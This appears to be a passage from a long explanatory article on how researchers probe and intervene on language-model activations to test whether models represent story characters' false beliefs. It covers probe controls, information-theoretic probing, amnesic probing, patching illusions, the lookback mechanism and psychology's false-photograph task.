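Another check is to hold out wordings as well as stories. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) probed for grammatical properties such as the tense of a sentence's main verb. They split their data so that no word carrying the property appeared in both the training and test sets. Researchers studying belief could split phrases such as "does not see", "is looking away" and "has left the room" in the same way.

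### Did the model do the work, or the probe?

A powerful probe can learn a task by itself or memorise its training data. For example, if a probe with a hidden layer receives the two separate facts about Noor, it can compute their product, so its high accuracy does not show that the model had already computed it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. If "dog" happened to get tag 12, then every "dog" in every sentence had tag 12, in training and in testing. A probe can predict such tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They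 then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate, but it could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on the real tags.

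A control task for beliefs could attach a random label to each story's setting. Every statement in a coffee-shop story might count as "true" and every statement in a fishing story as "false", with new stories from the same settings in the test set. Suppose that two probes then gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| Probe | Noor's beliefs (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
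| Linear | 82 | 57 | 25 |
| One hidden layer | 86 | 83 | 3 |

The linear probe would be better evidence, even though it is less accurate. But high selectivity would not rule out the possibility that the probe uses the rule about "not". That cue correlates with the real labels but not with the random ones, so a probe relying on it would also have high selectivity.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject selectivity as a guide. They argue that knowing a language partly means memorising words, so a measure of linguistic knowledge should not penalise memorisation. In their view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, because a weaker one underestimates what the activations contain. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, note that there is still no consensus on how complex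 a probe should be, and they report results for both linear and more complex probes.

The argument for using a simple probe is stronger for Noor's belief. The aim is to find out whether the model has combined what she saw with what the statement says, and a complex probe can combine them itself.

### Why shuffled labels prove little

Bortoletto and colleagues used a different kind of control, training probes on shuffled labels. These probes stayed at chance, so the researchers concluded that their original probes had not relied on spurious patterns.

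The result on held-out stories was almost inevitable. Shuffling removes any connection between a test story's label and either its text or the training labels, so no probe can predict that label better than chance, however much it can memorise. A probe with 16,385 parameters, the largest size in the study, can fit random labels perfectly on thousands of training examples and still score 50% on new ones. Hewitt and Liang's labels are also random, but they stay attached to words that reappear in the test set, so a probe that memorises them scores higher.

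Shuffling the labels also breaks their link to every surface cue. A probe that relied on "not" and a probe that read Noor's belief would both fall to chance, so the control can't distinguish them. It can reveal mistakes in the experiment, such as testing a probe on its own training examples. Memorising individual stories was already a poor explanation for the original scores, because it does not help with new stories.

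Bortoletto and colleagues' other control is a better test of whether the probe's capacity explains its accuracy. They reduced the activations to the 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions of greatest variation and trained probes on those alone. A fairly small number of directions was generally enough to recover most of the accuracy. A probe with 100 inputs can memorise much less than one with several thousand, so this is evidence that size alone does not explain the results. The control does not rule out surface cues, since a word like "not" may well affect the directions of greatest variation.

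The two kinds of control are easy to confuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This description omits that the test works only if something in the test set keeps the random label it had in training.

Researchers can also use both kinds of control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's written reasoning to predict which will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation comes. One control gives each position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position,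 which preserves any advantage from position alone. All 50 main probes did better than this second control.

A belief study could shuffle labels in the same way, but only among examples that share the same cues. For example, it could group examples by whether the statement describes the old or the new state and whether the story contains "not", then shuffle labels within each group. If the original probe did no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, the cues would be enough to explain its accuracy. In Noor's original stories, each such group contains only one protagonist label, so shuffling would change nothing. Separating the cues from the label would require new wordings.

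### The text already contains the answer

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to asking whether activations "contain" a property. Let S be the text, R the model's activations and T the label. The mutual information I(T; R) measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. A model computes R from S by a fixed procedure, and processing can lose information about T but never add any:

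I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Now suppose that no two texts produce exactly the same activations, which is very likely when the activations are long lists of numbers. Then one could in principle work back from the activations to the text, so nothing has been lost either, and

I(T; R) = I(T; S)

A careful reader can work out Noor's belief from the story, so the model's activations also contain that information, even if the model always answers the question wrongly. The same is true of a network with random weights, as long as different texts produce different activations. The presence of the information in the activations is therefore not a discovery about the model.

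The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision and does not establish how large a probe or how much data one would need. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and they suggest studying this instead. In Noor's case, recovering her belief from the text takes some reasoning, while recovering it from an activation proportional to s × m would take almost none.

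### Measuring how easy the information is to extract

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily information can be extracted by treating probing as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations are clearly related to the labels, Alice and Bob can both learn the relationship from the first few labels and use it to compress the rest.

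In the simpler of their two methods, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block contains t₁ labels, with K possible values each, and she sends it without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on everything sent so far, and use its predictions to encode the next block. The total length in bits is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. A probe that learns quickly makes the message short.

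Suppose there are 1,000 protagonist labels, and each takes one bit to encode if no pattern has been found. Probes on two models both reach 80% accuracy, at which point a label takes about 0.72 bits on average if the probe's confidence matches its accuracy. The first model's probe reaches that accuracy after 50 examples, so the message takes about 50 + 950 × 0.72 = 734 bits. The second model's probe stays at chance for 800 examples, so the message takes about 800 + 200 × 0.72 = 944 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but Noor's belief is much easier to extract from the first model.

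This measure can reverse a conclusion based on accuracy. When Voita and Titov probed the word vectors at the bottom of ELMo, accuracy was higher for Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The probe could memorise the random tags, but they took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones.

Voita and Titov also compared the trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. A probe on the random version's first layer still tagged parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. The message lengths differed more, at 294 kilobits for the random version and 192 for the trained one. Comparisons with untrained networks are useful for the same reason as bag-of-words baselines. If Noor's belief were almost as easy to extract after a network with random weights had processed the story, training would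 have done little to make it extractable.

### Information that a model contains but does not use

Information can be easy to extract from a model and still make no difference to what the model does. Ravichander and colleagues showed this by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then probing them for a property that the task could not depend on. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision.

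Probes could still read tense from these networks. For one type of network, probe accuracy was 82.8% when the network had been trained on past-tense sentences and 82.9% when it had been trained on the same number of ordinary ones, while guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors. When the researchers trained the same type of network on the full data but started with random word vectors, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

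A language model's training is much broader, and tracking what characters know may well help it predict text. But the same thing could happen on a smaller scale. A model might carry information about what Noor saw because it helped predict the next sentence of the story, but not use that information when answering a question about her.

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by removing it and seeing what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it used from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of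 random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes could detect both parts of speech and phrase boundaries, but of the two, only removing parts of speech seriously damaged word prediction. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy was not clearly related to importance for word prediction. The result for grammatical relations, in the last row, is harder to interpret because removing them took out 738 directions, nearly all that BERT has at that layer, and removing that many random directions was almost as harmful.

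The result also depends on the model's task. In this experiment, BERT's input included the words it had to predict. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did. "Unused" therefore means unused for a particular task at a particular place in the network.

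*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the method as a test with four steps, and proposes more precise ways of removing a property. Applied to Noor, the steps would be:

1. Check that a probe can read the protagonist label.
2. Remove that information and check that the model gets worse at saying what Noor believes.
3. Check that removing the same amount of random information does less damage.
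4. Give the model the correct label back and check that its performance recovers.

In Noor's story, researchers also need to check that the model still answers correctly when asked what is really in the pitcher. The method can also miss a representation that the model does use, because it removes only what a linear probe can read. If researchers removed the product s × m but left s and m in place, later layers could recompute the product, and the model's answers might not change.

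A probe that can read Noor's belief at the end of a story may also be picking up what remains of an earlier computation. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) followed a model as it worked through nested logical expressions in writing, and used a geometric measure of how cleanly the activations separate "true" from "false" for each step. Separation rose sharply just before the model wrote the result of a step, fell soon afterwards, and rose again when a later step needed the result. Ordinary probes stayed accurate long after the step was finished.

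A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. Dimofte and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the next move of a model navigating a grid, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The probe was trained on random positions in the model's reasoning. It scored 66% on other random positions, but 75% on positions where a separate method suggested that the model was preparing to write about direction. The main belief studies read only the last token of the statement. Low accuracy there does not show that the information is missing at Noor's name or at the sentence about what she saw.

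### Interventions can mislead too

Changing a model's activations gives more direct evidence that the model uses a representation than reading them does, but the change itself can create the effect. A steering vector added at high strength can produce activations that no story would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. In other cases, the unusual activations produce the expected answer by triggering a process that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

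Researchers have no general way to tell which of the two has happened. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so researchers have no known cases to check a proposed test against.

Interventions also have side effects. Removing one property can remove others that tend to occur with it, and steering towards a character's view can simply change a model's default answer, as seems to have happened with DeepSeek. Ablation can also hide a component's role, because some components are inactive until another fails and then take over its work. Switching off a head that normally handles Noor's belief might therefore have little effect.

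A subtler problem arises when researchers patch only one direction within a component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a tiny network that copies its input to its output. An input x sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Only the third unit passes information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0.

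With input 3, the hidden units are (3, 0, 3), and with input 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (3, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. If researchers instead patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the patch spreads the first unit's difference of 2 over both units, giving (4, 1, 3) and an output of 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This patch works just as well, although neither of the units it changed normally carries the input to the output. It works because it uses the difference in the first unit to change the second, which can affect the output but normally doesn't.

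Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John were shopping, and John handed the milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had shown that it uses the order of the two names. The researchers searched for directions that would make it behave as if the names were in the opposite order, first in one feed-forward layer and then in the residual stream. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

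| What they patched | Feed-forward layer (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8 | 124 |
| The direction they found | 47 | 141 |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect on the output | 14 | 128 |

In the feed-forward layer, the direction seemed to matter a lot, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, most of its effect disappeared. In the residual stream, the effect survived both checks. Anyone who finds a direction that changes a model's answer about Noor can run the same checks.

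These signs are not conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the residual stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine, also had a larger effect than patching everything. A patch can also open an unused route without making the activations unusually large, so checking their size is not enough. Other researchers have replied that the effects of such patches can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is partly artificial in the tiny network, because describing the hidden layer with different axes makes the "illusory" direction the genuine one.

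The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most. Zhu and colleagues took their directions from probes instead, which makes this illusion less likely but does not protect against the other side effects.

### What would count as representing Noor's belief?

Even perfect experiments would not settle what a representation has to do to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a model can meet to varying degrees. The conditions apply to what a model itself takes to be true, so the last column of the table adapts them to beliefs that the model attributes to someone else.

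| Condition | The model's own beliefs | Noor's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What researchers read from the activations is mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer | It matches what Noor should believe, given what she saw and heard |
| Coherence | It stays consistent when a statement is reworded, negated or combined with another | It stays consistent for Noor, even where her beliefs differ from the facts |
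| Uniformity | The same method of reading works for cities, numbers and people | It works for other characters, other objects and other ways of learning something |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces its output | The model relies on it for questions about Noor, but not for questions about the milk |

The accuracy requirement changes the most when the beliefs belong to a story character rather than to the model. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. They decided against it because nobody can say which false things a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet. This is easier for a character such as Noor, because the story states what she saw and researchers can work out what she should believe, whether or not it is true.

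High accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects the property researchers want, because it may be detecting another property that coincides with it. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The training statements contained no negations, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Similarly, in Noor's false-belief story, what she believes is also what was true at the start, so a probe could be detecting either. The two differ only in the version where she sees the swap.

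Consistency isn't enough either. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent as "this is true". In Noor's case, "this was true before the swap" is also consistent, but it has nothing to do with her. Attributed beliefs also allow exceptions to consistency that a model's own beliefs do not. If a story says a character holds two contradictory beliefs, an accurate representation of that character should contain the contradiction.

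Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion requires a direction to keep its meaning across topics, so that it doesn't mean "true" for one and "false" for another. Good results on new stories are not enough to show this. The directions that Zhu and colleagues found using BigToM also helped on ToMi, which is some evidence of uniformity, but both tests use characters who miss a physical change. A stronger test would include characters who have heard a lie, misread a sign or drawn the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

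Many philosophers would add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. The model can be wrong about what Noor believes, whether or not her belief about the milk is true. If some activations are the model's representation of her belief, they should indicate "almond" when the model wrongly answers that she believes the pitcher contains almond milk.

Researchers can test this on the stories that a model gets wrong. If a probe still gives the correct label for those stories, it has probably found information about Noor that the model did not use. A probe that makes the same mistakes as the model, on the same stories, would be better evidence of how the model represents Noor's belief.

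## How does a model work out who believes what?

In short stories, at least three language models seem to work out who believes what by lookup. They mark each character, object and state with its place in the order of the story, then use those marks to find the right state when asked a question. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this procedure in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and then found it in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They propose a sequence of steps from story to answer and predict what the model will output when researchers interfere with each step.

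### Stories that differ in one detail

Prakash and colleagues wrote a set of simple stories called CausalToM, each with two characters, two objects and two states. In the running example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes the bottle or the cup contains. In the basic version, neither sees what the other does, so Carla has no belief about what is in the bottle, and the right answer about her belief is "unknown". Other versions add sentences about who can observe whom.

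Copying activations from one run into another is informative only if the two stories differ in a known way. This is hard to arrange with BigToM. If opening a gate causes a flood, for example, a version in which the gate stays shut cannot include the flood. In CausalToM, researchers can change any name, container or drink, or reverse the order of the sentences, and the story still makes sense.

The stories are also simple in that no character has a false belief. Each character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, so "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The prompt states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or see. Results on the basic stories therefore show how a model connects a person, a container and a drink, but provide little evidence about how it handles false beliefs.

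Most of the 15 models that Prakash and colleagues tested did badly. Only three scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about who sees whom. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 92% with them and 95% without, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 31% with them and 72% without.

### Ordering IDs, pointers and addresses

An ordering ID is a part of the activations that marks whether a character, object or state is the first or second of its type to appear in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their type, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second. The ID depends on this order rather than on the word itself, so if the story began with Carla, she would be the first character.

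The model uses these marks in what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It copies one piece of information to two places: an earlier token, where the copy is called the address and sits beside some content called the payload, and a later token, where the copy is called the pointer. An attention head at the later token then finds the address that matches the pointer and brings the payload forward. Similarly, a library reader finds a book by matching the call number on a slip to the one on the book's spine.

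Attention heads find a match by multiplying vectors. For a later token t and an earlier token s, a head computes

q = W_Q r_t, k = W_K r_s, weight(t → s) ∝ exp(q · k / √d)

Here r is the residual stream at each token, W_Q and W_K are matrices that the model learned in training, and d is the length of q and k. If r_t contains a pointer and r_s contains the matching address, q · k is large. For example, if q · k / √d is 6 for the matching token and 1 for the only other candidate, their attention weights are in the ratio e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, so the matching token gets over 99% of the attention weight.

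Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might produce such a procedure because a transformer reads the story before the question, and preparing an answer to every possible question would be wasteful. The model can instead label the contents of the story and fetch what it needs later.

### From "Carla" and "cup" to "coffee"

For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the proposed steps are as follows:

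1. The token "beer" receives the address "first character, first object" and the payload "first state". The token "coffee" receives "second character, second object" and "second state".
2. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the pointer "second character, second object" reaches the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer".
3. In the binding lookback, this pointer matches the address at "coffee" and brings "second state" to the colon.
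4. In the answer lookback, "second state" is itself the pointer. It matches the second drink in the story and brings back the word "coffee".

The model thus finds the position of the answer before it retrieves the word. If the question were about Carla and the bottle, the pointer would be "second character, first object", which matches neither drink. The algorithm that Prakash and colleagues wrote out has no step for a failed match, so it doesn't explain how the model reaches the answer "unknown".

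### An answer that neither run gave

Prakash and colleagues tested the proposal using causal abstraction. In this method, researchers write their hypothesis as a small program, called a causal model, whose variables here include the pointer and the payload. They propose which activations in the language model correspond to each variable. If they are right, changing a variable in the program and changing the matching activations should lead to the same answer. Both new values come from a second story, so the test is called an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching in which the causal model predicts the language model's answer.

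Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of story pairs for which the prediction holds:

IIA = (1 / n) · Σᵢ [ model(oᵢ, activations from cᵢ) = program(oᵢ, variable from cᵢ) ]

Here oᵢ is the original story, cᵢ is the second story, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly without interference.

The most telling experiment starts from the story of Bob's beer and Carla's coffee, with the question about Carla and the cup. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink. The question is the same. Left alone, the model answers "coffee" to the first story and "tea" to the second. The researchers copied the activations at the final colon from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. The patched model's answer depends on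 what those activations contain:

| Content of the copied activations | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Neither the position of the answer nor the word | coffee |
| The position, "first state" | beer |
| The word itself | tea |

When the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they patched a layer after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The answer lookback therefore seems to happen between layers 52 and 56 of the model's 80 layers.

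The model had not answered "beer" in either run, and beer is Bob's drink, not Carla's. If the copied activations had encoded "tea", the model should have output "tea", and if they had encoded "whatever Carla poured", it should have output "coffee". The first drink is tea in the second story and beer in the original, so activations that encoded the position "first" would lead to "beer".

The original story has only two drinks, so another possible explanation is that the patch merely weakened "coffee", which could also leave "beer" as the answer. Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, three objects and three drinks, which allows two wrong answers instead of one, and they report the same mechanism. They could do this only for stories without sentences about who sees whom, because none of the three models reliably solved the longer stories that had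 them.

### Finding the earlier steps

To find the binding information, the researchers used a second story with the same people, containers and drinks but with the two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those at the same words in the second story, which changed only the binding information each word carried. At layers 33 to 38, this made the model answer "beer", because the binding information at "beer" now matched the question about Carla and the cup.

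Two more tests check whether the pointer and the address are copies of the same information. In both, the researchers swapped the marks on the characters and containers. If both copies change together, they still match, so the answer should stay "coffee". If the researchers hold the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changes, so the answer should become "beer". Both predictions held. A patch that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to change the answer only when the drinks' activations were fixed.

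| Layers | Tokens | What the activations determine |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers in the story | The order in which characters and objects appeared |
| 33–38 | Drinks | Which character and object each drink goes with, and its own position |
| 34–52 | Final colon | The position of the answer |
| After 56 | Final colon | The answer itself |

Prakash and colleagues also searched for a smaller set of directions that carry the pointer and the answer. Makelov and colleagues found that such searches can produce an illusion, but this is less of a concern here because patching the whole vector had the same effect.

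The patches show more than a probe could, because they reveal both the form of the information and how the model uses it. A probe for the word "coffee" at the final colon could fail at layer 45 even though the model has already determined which drink is the answer. A probe for "first or second" might succeed there, but it would not reveal what later layers do with the information. The results do not prove that the program is the only one that fits, since a different program could make the same predictions for these patches.

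### When one character watches the other

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer about what Bob believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback. It assigns a visibility ID to the sentence about who sees whom, keeps the ID there as an address, and copies it to the question as a pointer. The payload appears to be Carla's ordering ID, which the model could use to look up "second character, second object" when the question is about Bob.

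Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from stories where the character could see the other's actions, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Patching the visibility sentence worked at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did. They take this as a sign of a lookback, since patching only one leaves the pointer and the address mismatched.

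A simpler possible explanation for the gap is that the model copies the information directly but gradually, over several layers. Part of it would then be in each place for a while, so neither patch alone would be enough, but patching both would still work. The payload is also uncertain. Blocking attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences lowered accuracy, which suggests that the model needs something from them, but Prakash and colleagues describe their account of what it needs as speculation. This step, which links seeing to believing, is the part of the account closest to theory of mind, and it has the weakest support.

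### Back to Noor's milk

Prakash and colleagues also tried some of their tests on BigToM, a dataset with stories in which characters hold false beliefs. In one example, the correct answer for Noor was "almond milk". They replaced the final token's activations with those from an unrelated story, where the correct answer, "thrilling plot", was the first of two states. The model answered "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story, when they did this at layers 33 to 51, and "thrilling plot" when they did it after layer 59.

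The activations therefore carried information that applies to both stories and is not specific to milk. This information might not be an ordering ID, though, because the first state in BigToM is also the state before the change. The patch could encode either "the first one mentioned" or "the outdated one". Sahin and colleagues had the same ambiguity in their own belief stories, but they could separate the two meanings in Python code. There, certain attention heads encoded whether the stored value was outdated rather than its position.

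Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary. They also found that the pointer occupied quite different directions in the two sets of stories, so a probe trained on one set could fail on the other even if the model used the same algorithm for both.

### Belief and reality in conflict

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) built on the lookback account with stories in which belief and reality differ. They studied Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. In some stories, two people paint the same cup different colours and a third person sees only one of the painters. Swapping which painter the observer saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about the observer's belief in 99% of cases.

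Other stories state outright that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red. Steele and colleagues found one set of directions that represents a colour and another, at the end of the question, that selects which of the two colours the model reports. The first set does not distinguish belief from reality. Directions that the researchers fitted to control answers about Anna's belief had 87 to 95% as much effect on answers about the real cup.

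To test the second set, they copied its activations from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object and colour. The model switched from "red" to "blue" every time, and never named the colour from the other sentence. As with Bob's beer, the patch changed how the model found the answer rather than supplying the answer itself. Removing these directions from OLMo-2 lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random ones had almost no effect.

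Steele and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the activations at the colour words. From the first layer on, it classified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the belief clause or the reality clause. Yet the directions that controlled the answer at those same words did not distinguish between the two clauses. The probe had found information that was present but did not determine the answer, and it may have detected little more than the word "believes".

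This work extends the lookback account more than it replicates it. Steele and colleagues did not test whether their selecting directions form the pointer that attention matches to an address. Their sentences also come from a few templates, and one of their secondary controls failed on the Qwen models.

### Longer lists and changing contents

Ordering IDs may be less useful in stories with many characters. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 facts like "Ann loves ale". Position controlled the patched model's answer at the start and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from positions near the right one, suggesting that the model represented position only roughly. To compensate, the models also searched by the name in the question, or used a pointer tied directly to the answer.

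The pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, a formula combining all three methods matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating every answer as equally likely. The tests used lists of facts rather than beliefs, but the binding step in CausalToM is the same kind of task. The account of two-character stories may therefore be right for those stories but not describe how a model handles many characters.

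Another difficulty is keeping track of contents that change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token detected whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is 50%). Probes for identifying which box held each object stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). The model seems to gather the relevant information when the question arrives rather than keep an up-to-date record of every box, which fits the lookback account.

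Adding an object to a box worked much like a lookback, but removing one did not. The model gave the removed object a tag that suppressed it as an answer for every box, not just the one it had left, which led to predictable mistakes. Tang and colleagues did not study beliefs, but many false-belief stories involve a removal. If a model suppressed "oat milk" everywhere once the coworker had replaced it, the model would have trouble answering that Noor still thinks the oat milk is there. CausalToM cannot reveal this problem because its characters fill each container only once.

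### Nested beliefs and wrong answers

Prakash and colleagues examined only correct answers, and only beliefs about objects. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. Many published questions of this kind are easier than they look, because a single event, such as all four people watching the cake move together, settles the answer at every level. In this paper's stories, each level depends on a different event. Without written reasoning, four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief and 20.0% on questions with four levels. People who could not reread the stories scored only 33.3% across all levels.

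To see where the answers came from, You and colleagues blocked two other models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, from using particular paragraphs. When a model was right, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event divided the probability of its answer by more than 100,000. On four-level questions, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's gave the answer to a question with fewer levels. For errors of this kind at any depth, the paragraph that most affected the answer was usually the one that settled the shallower question (81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen).

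In such mistakes, the lookup seems to work but use the wrong pointer. This is an interpretation, since You et al. did not locate pointers or addresses, but it suggests how the lookback account could also explain failures.

Both sets of stories are artificial and tell the model what each character did, saw or heard. In ordinary life, people also infer beliefs from behaviour. For example, someone who reaches for an umbrella probably thinks it is raining. The lookback experiments did not test this kind of inference.

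## Is the machinery for beliefs specific to minds?

A lookback, the matching procedure that connects a character to a drink, would connect parcels to addresses equally well. A model might therefore answer questions about Noor using machinery that is not specific to minds. Testing this requires a task with the same structure as a false-belief story but without a believer. Developmental psychologists have had such a task since the 1980s, with a photograph in place of the belief.

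### Photographs that go out of date

Most three-year-olds fail the false-belief task, and many psychologists thought this was because children that age did not yet understand something about minds. Zaitchik-Samet (1989), in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, tested this idea with puppets and a Polaroid camera. In one skit, Bert photographs a rubber duck on a bed, and Ernie then puts the duck back in the bathtub. The child sees only the back of the photo and has to say where the duck is in the picture. If beliefs are hard because they are mental, this question should be easier than one about what a puppet thinks.

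Three- and four-year-olds did no better than guessing on the photographs. Another group of four-year-olds, who first had to recall where the object was when the camera clicked, scored 72% on photographs and 94% on beliefs. A third task used a simple machine that produced no picture. When the child pulled out a rod, one toy dropped down a tube and a second toy then stayed at the top. Three-year-olds correctly located the toys 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so they could keep track of what a machine did to two objects. Zaitchik-Samet concluded that beliefs may be hard for them "not because they're mental but because they're representations".

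Two tasks can have similar average scores even if they test different abilities, though. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues gave 66 children both tasks and again found similar averages. But 16 children passed only the belief task and 12 only the photograph task, and the correlation between the two was just 0.15. In a follow-up with a drawing instead of a photo, pointing at the back of the drawing raised the children's score from 53% to 94%. They had apparently been unsure whether the question was about the picture or the real scene.

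The two tasks also differ more basically, because a photo of the duck on the bed still accurately shows the past, whereas Noor's belief is about the pitcher now and is wrong. Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, argue that a false sign is a better match for a false belief. The "oat milk" label on Noor's pitcher would be a false sign, because it misdescribes what the pitcher contains now.

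The choice of comparison task affects the evidence from autism, which *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (Saxe, 2006) described as the clearest sign of a specific ability to understand beliefs. Children with autism often fail false-belief tasks but pass the photograph task. However, Perner and Leekam point out that these children also find a task with misleading signals very hard.

### The same comparison in the brain

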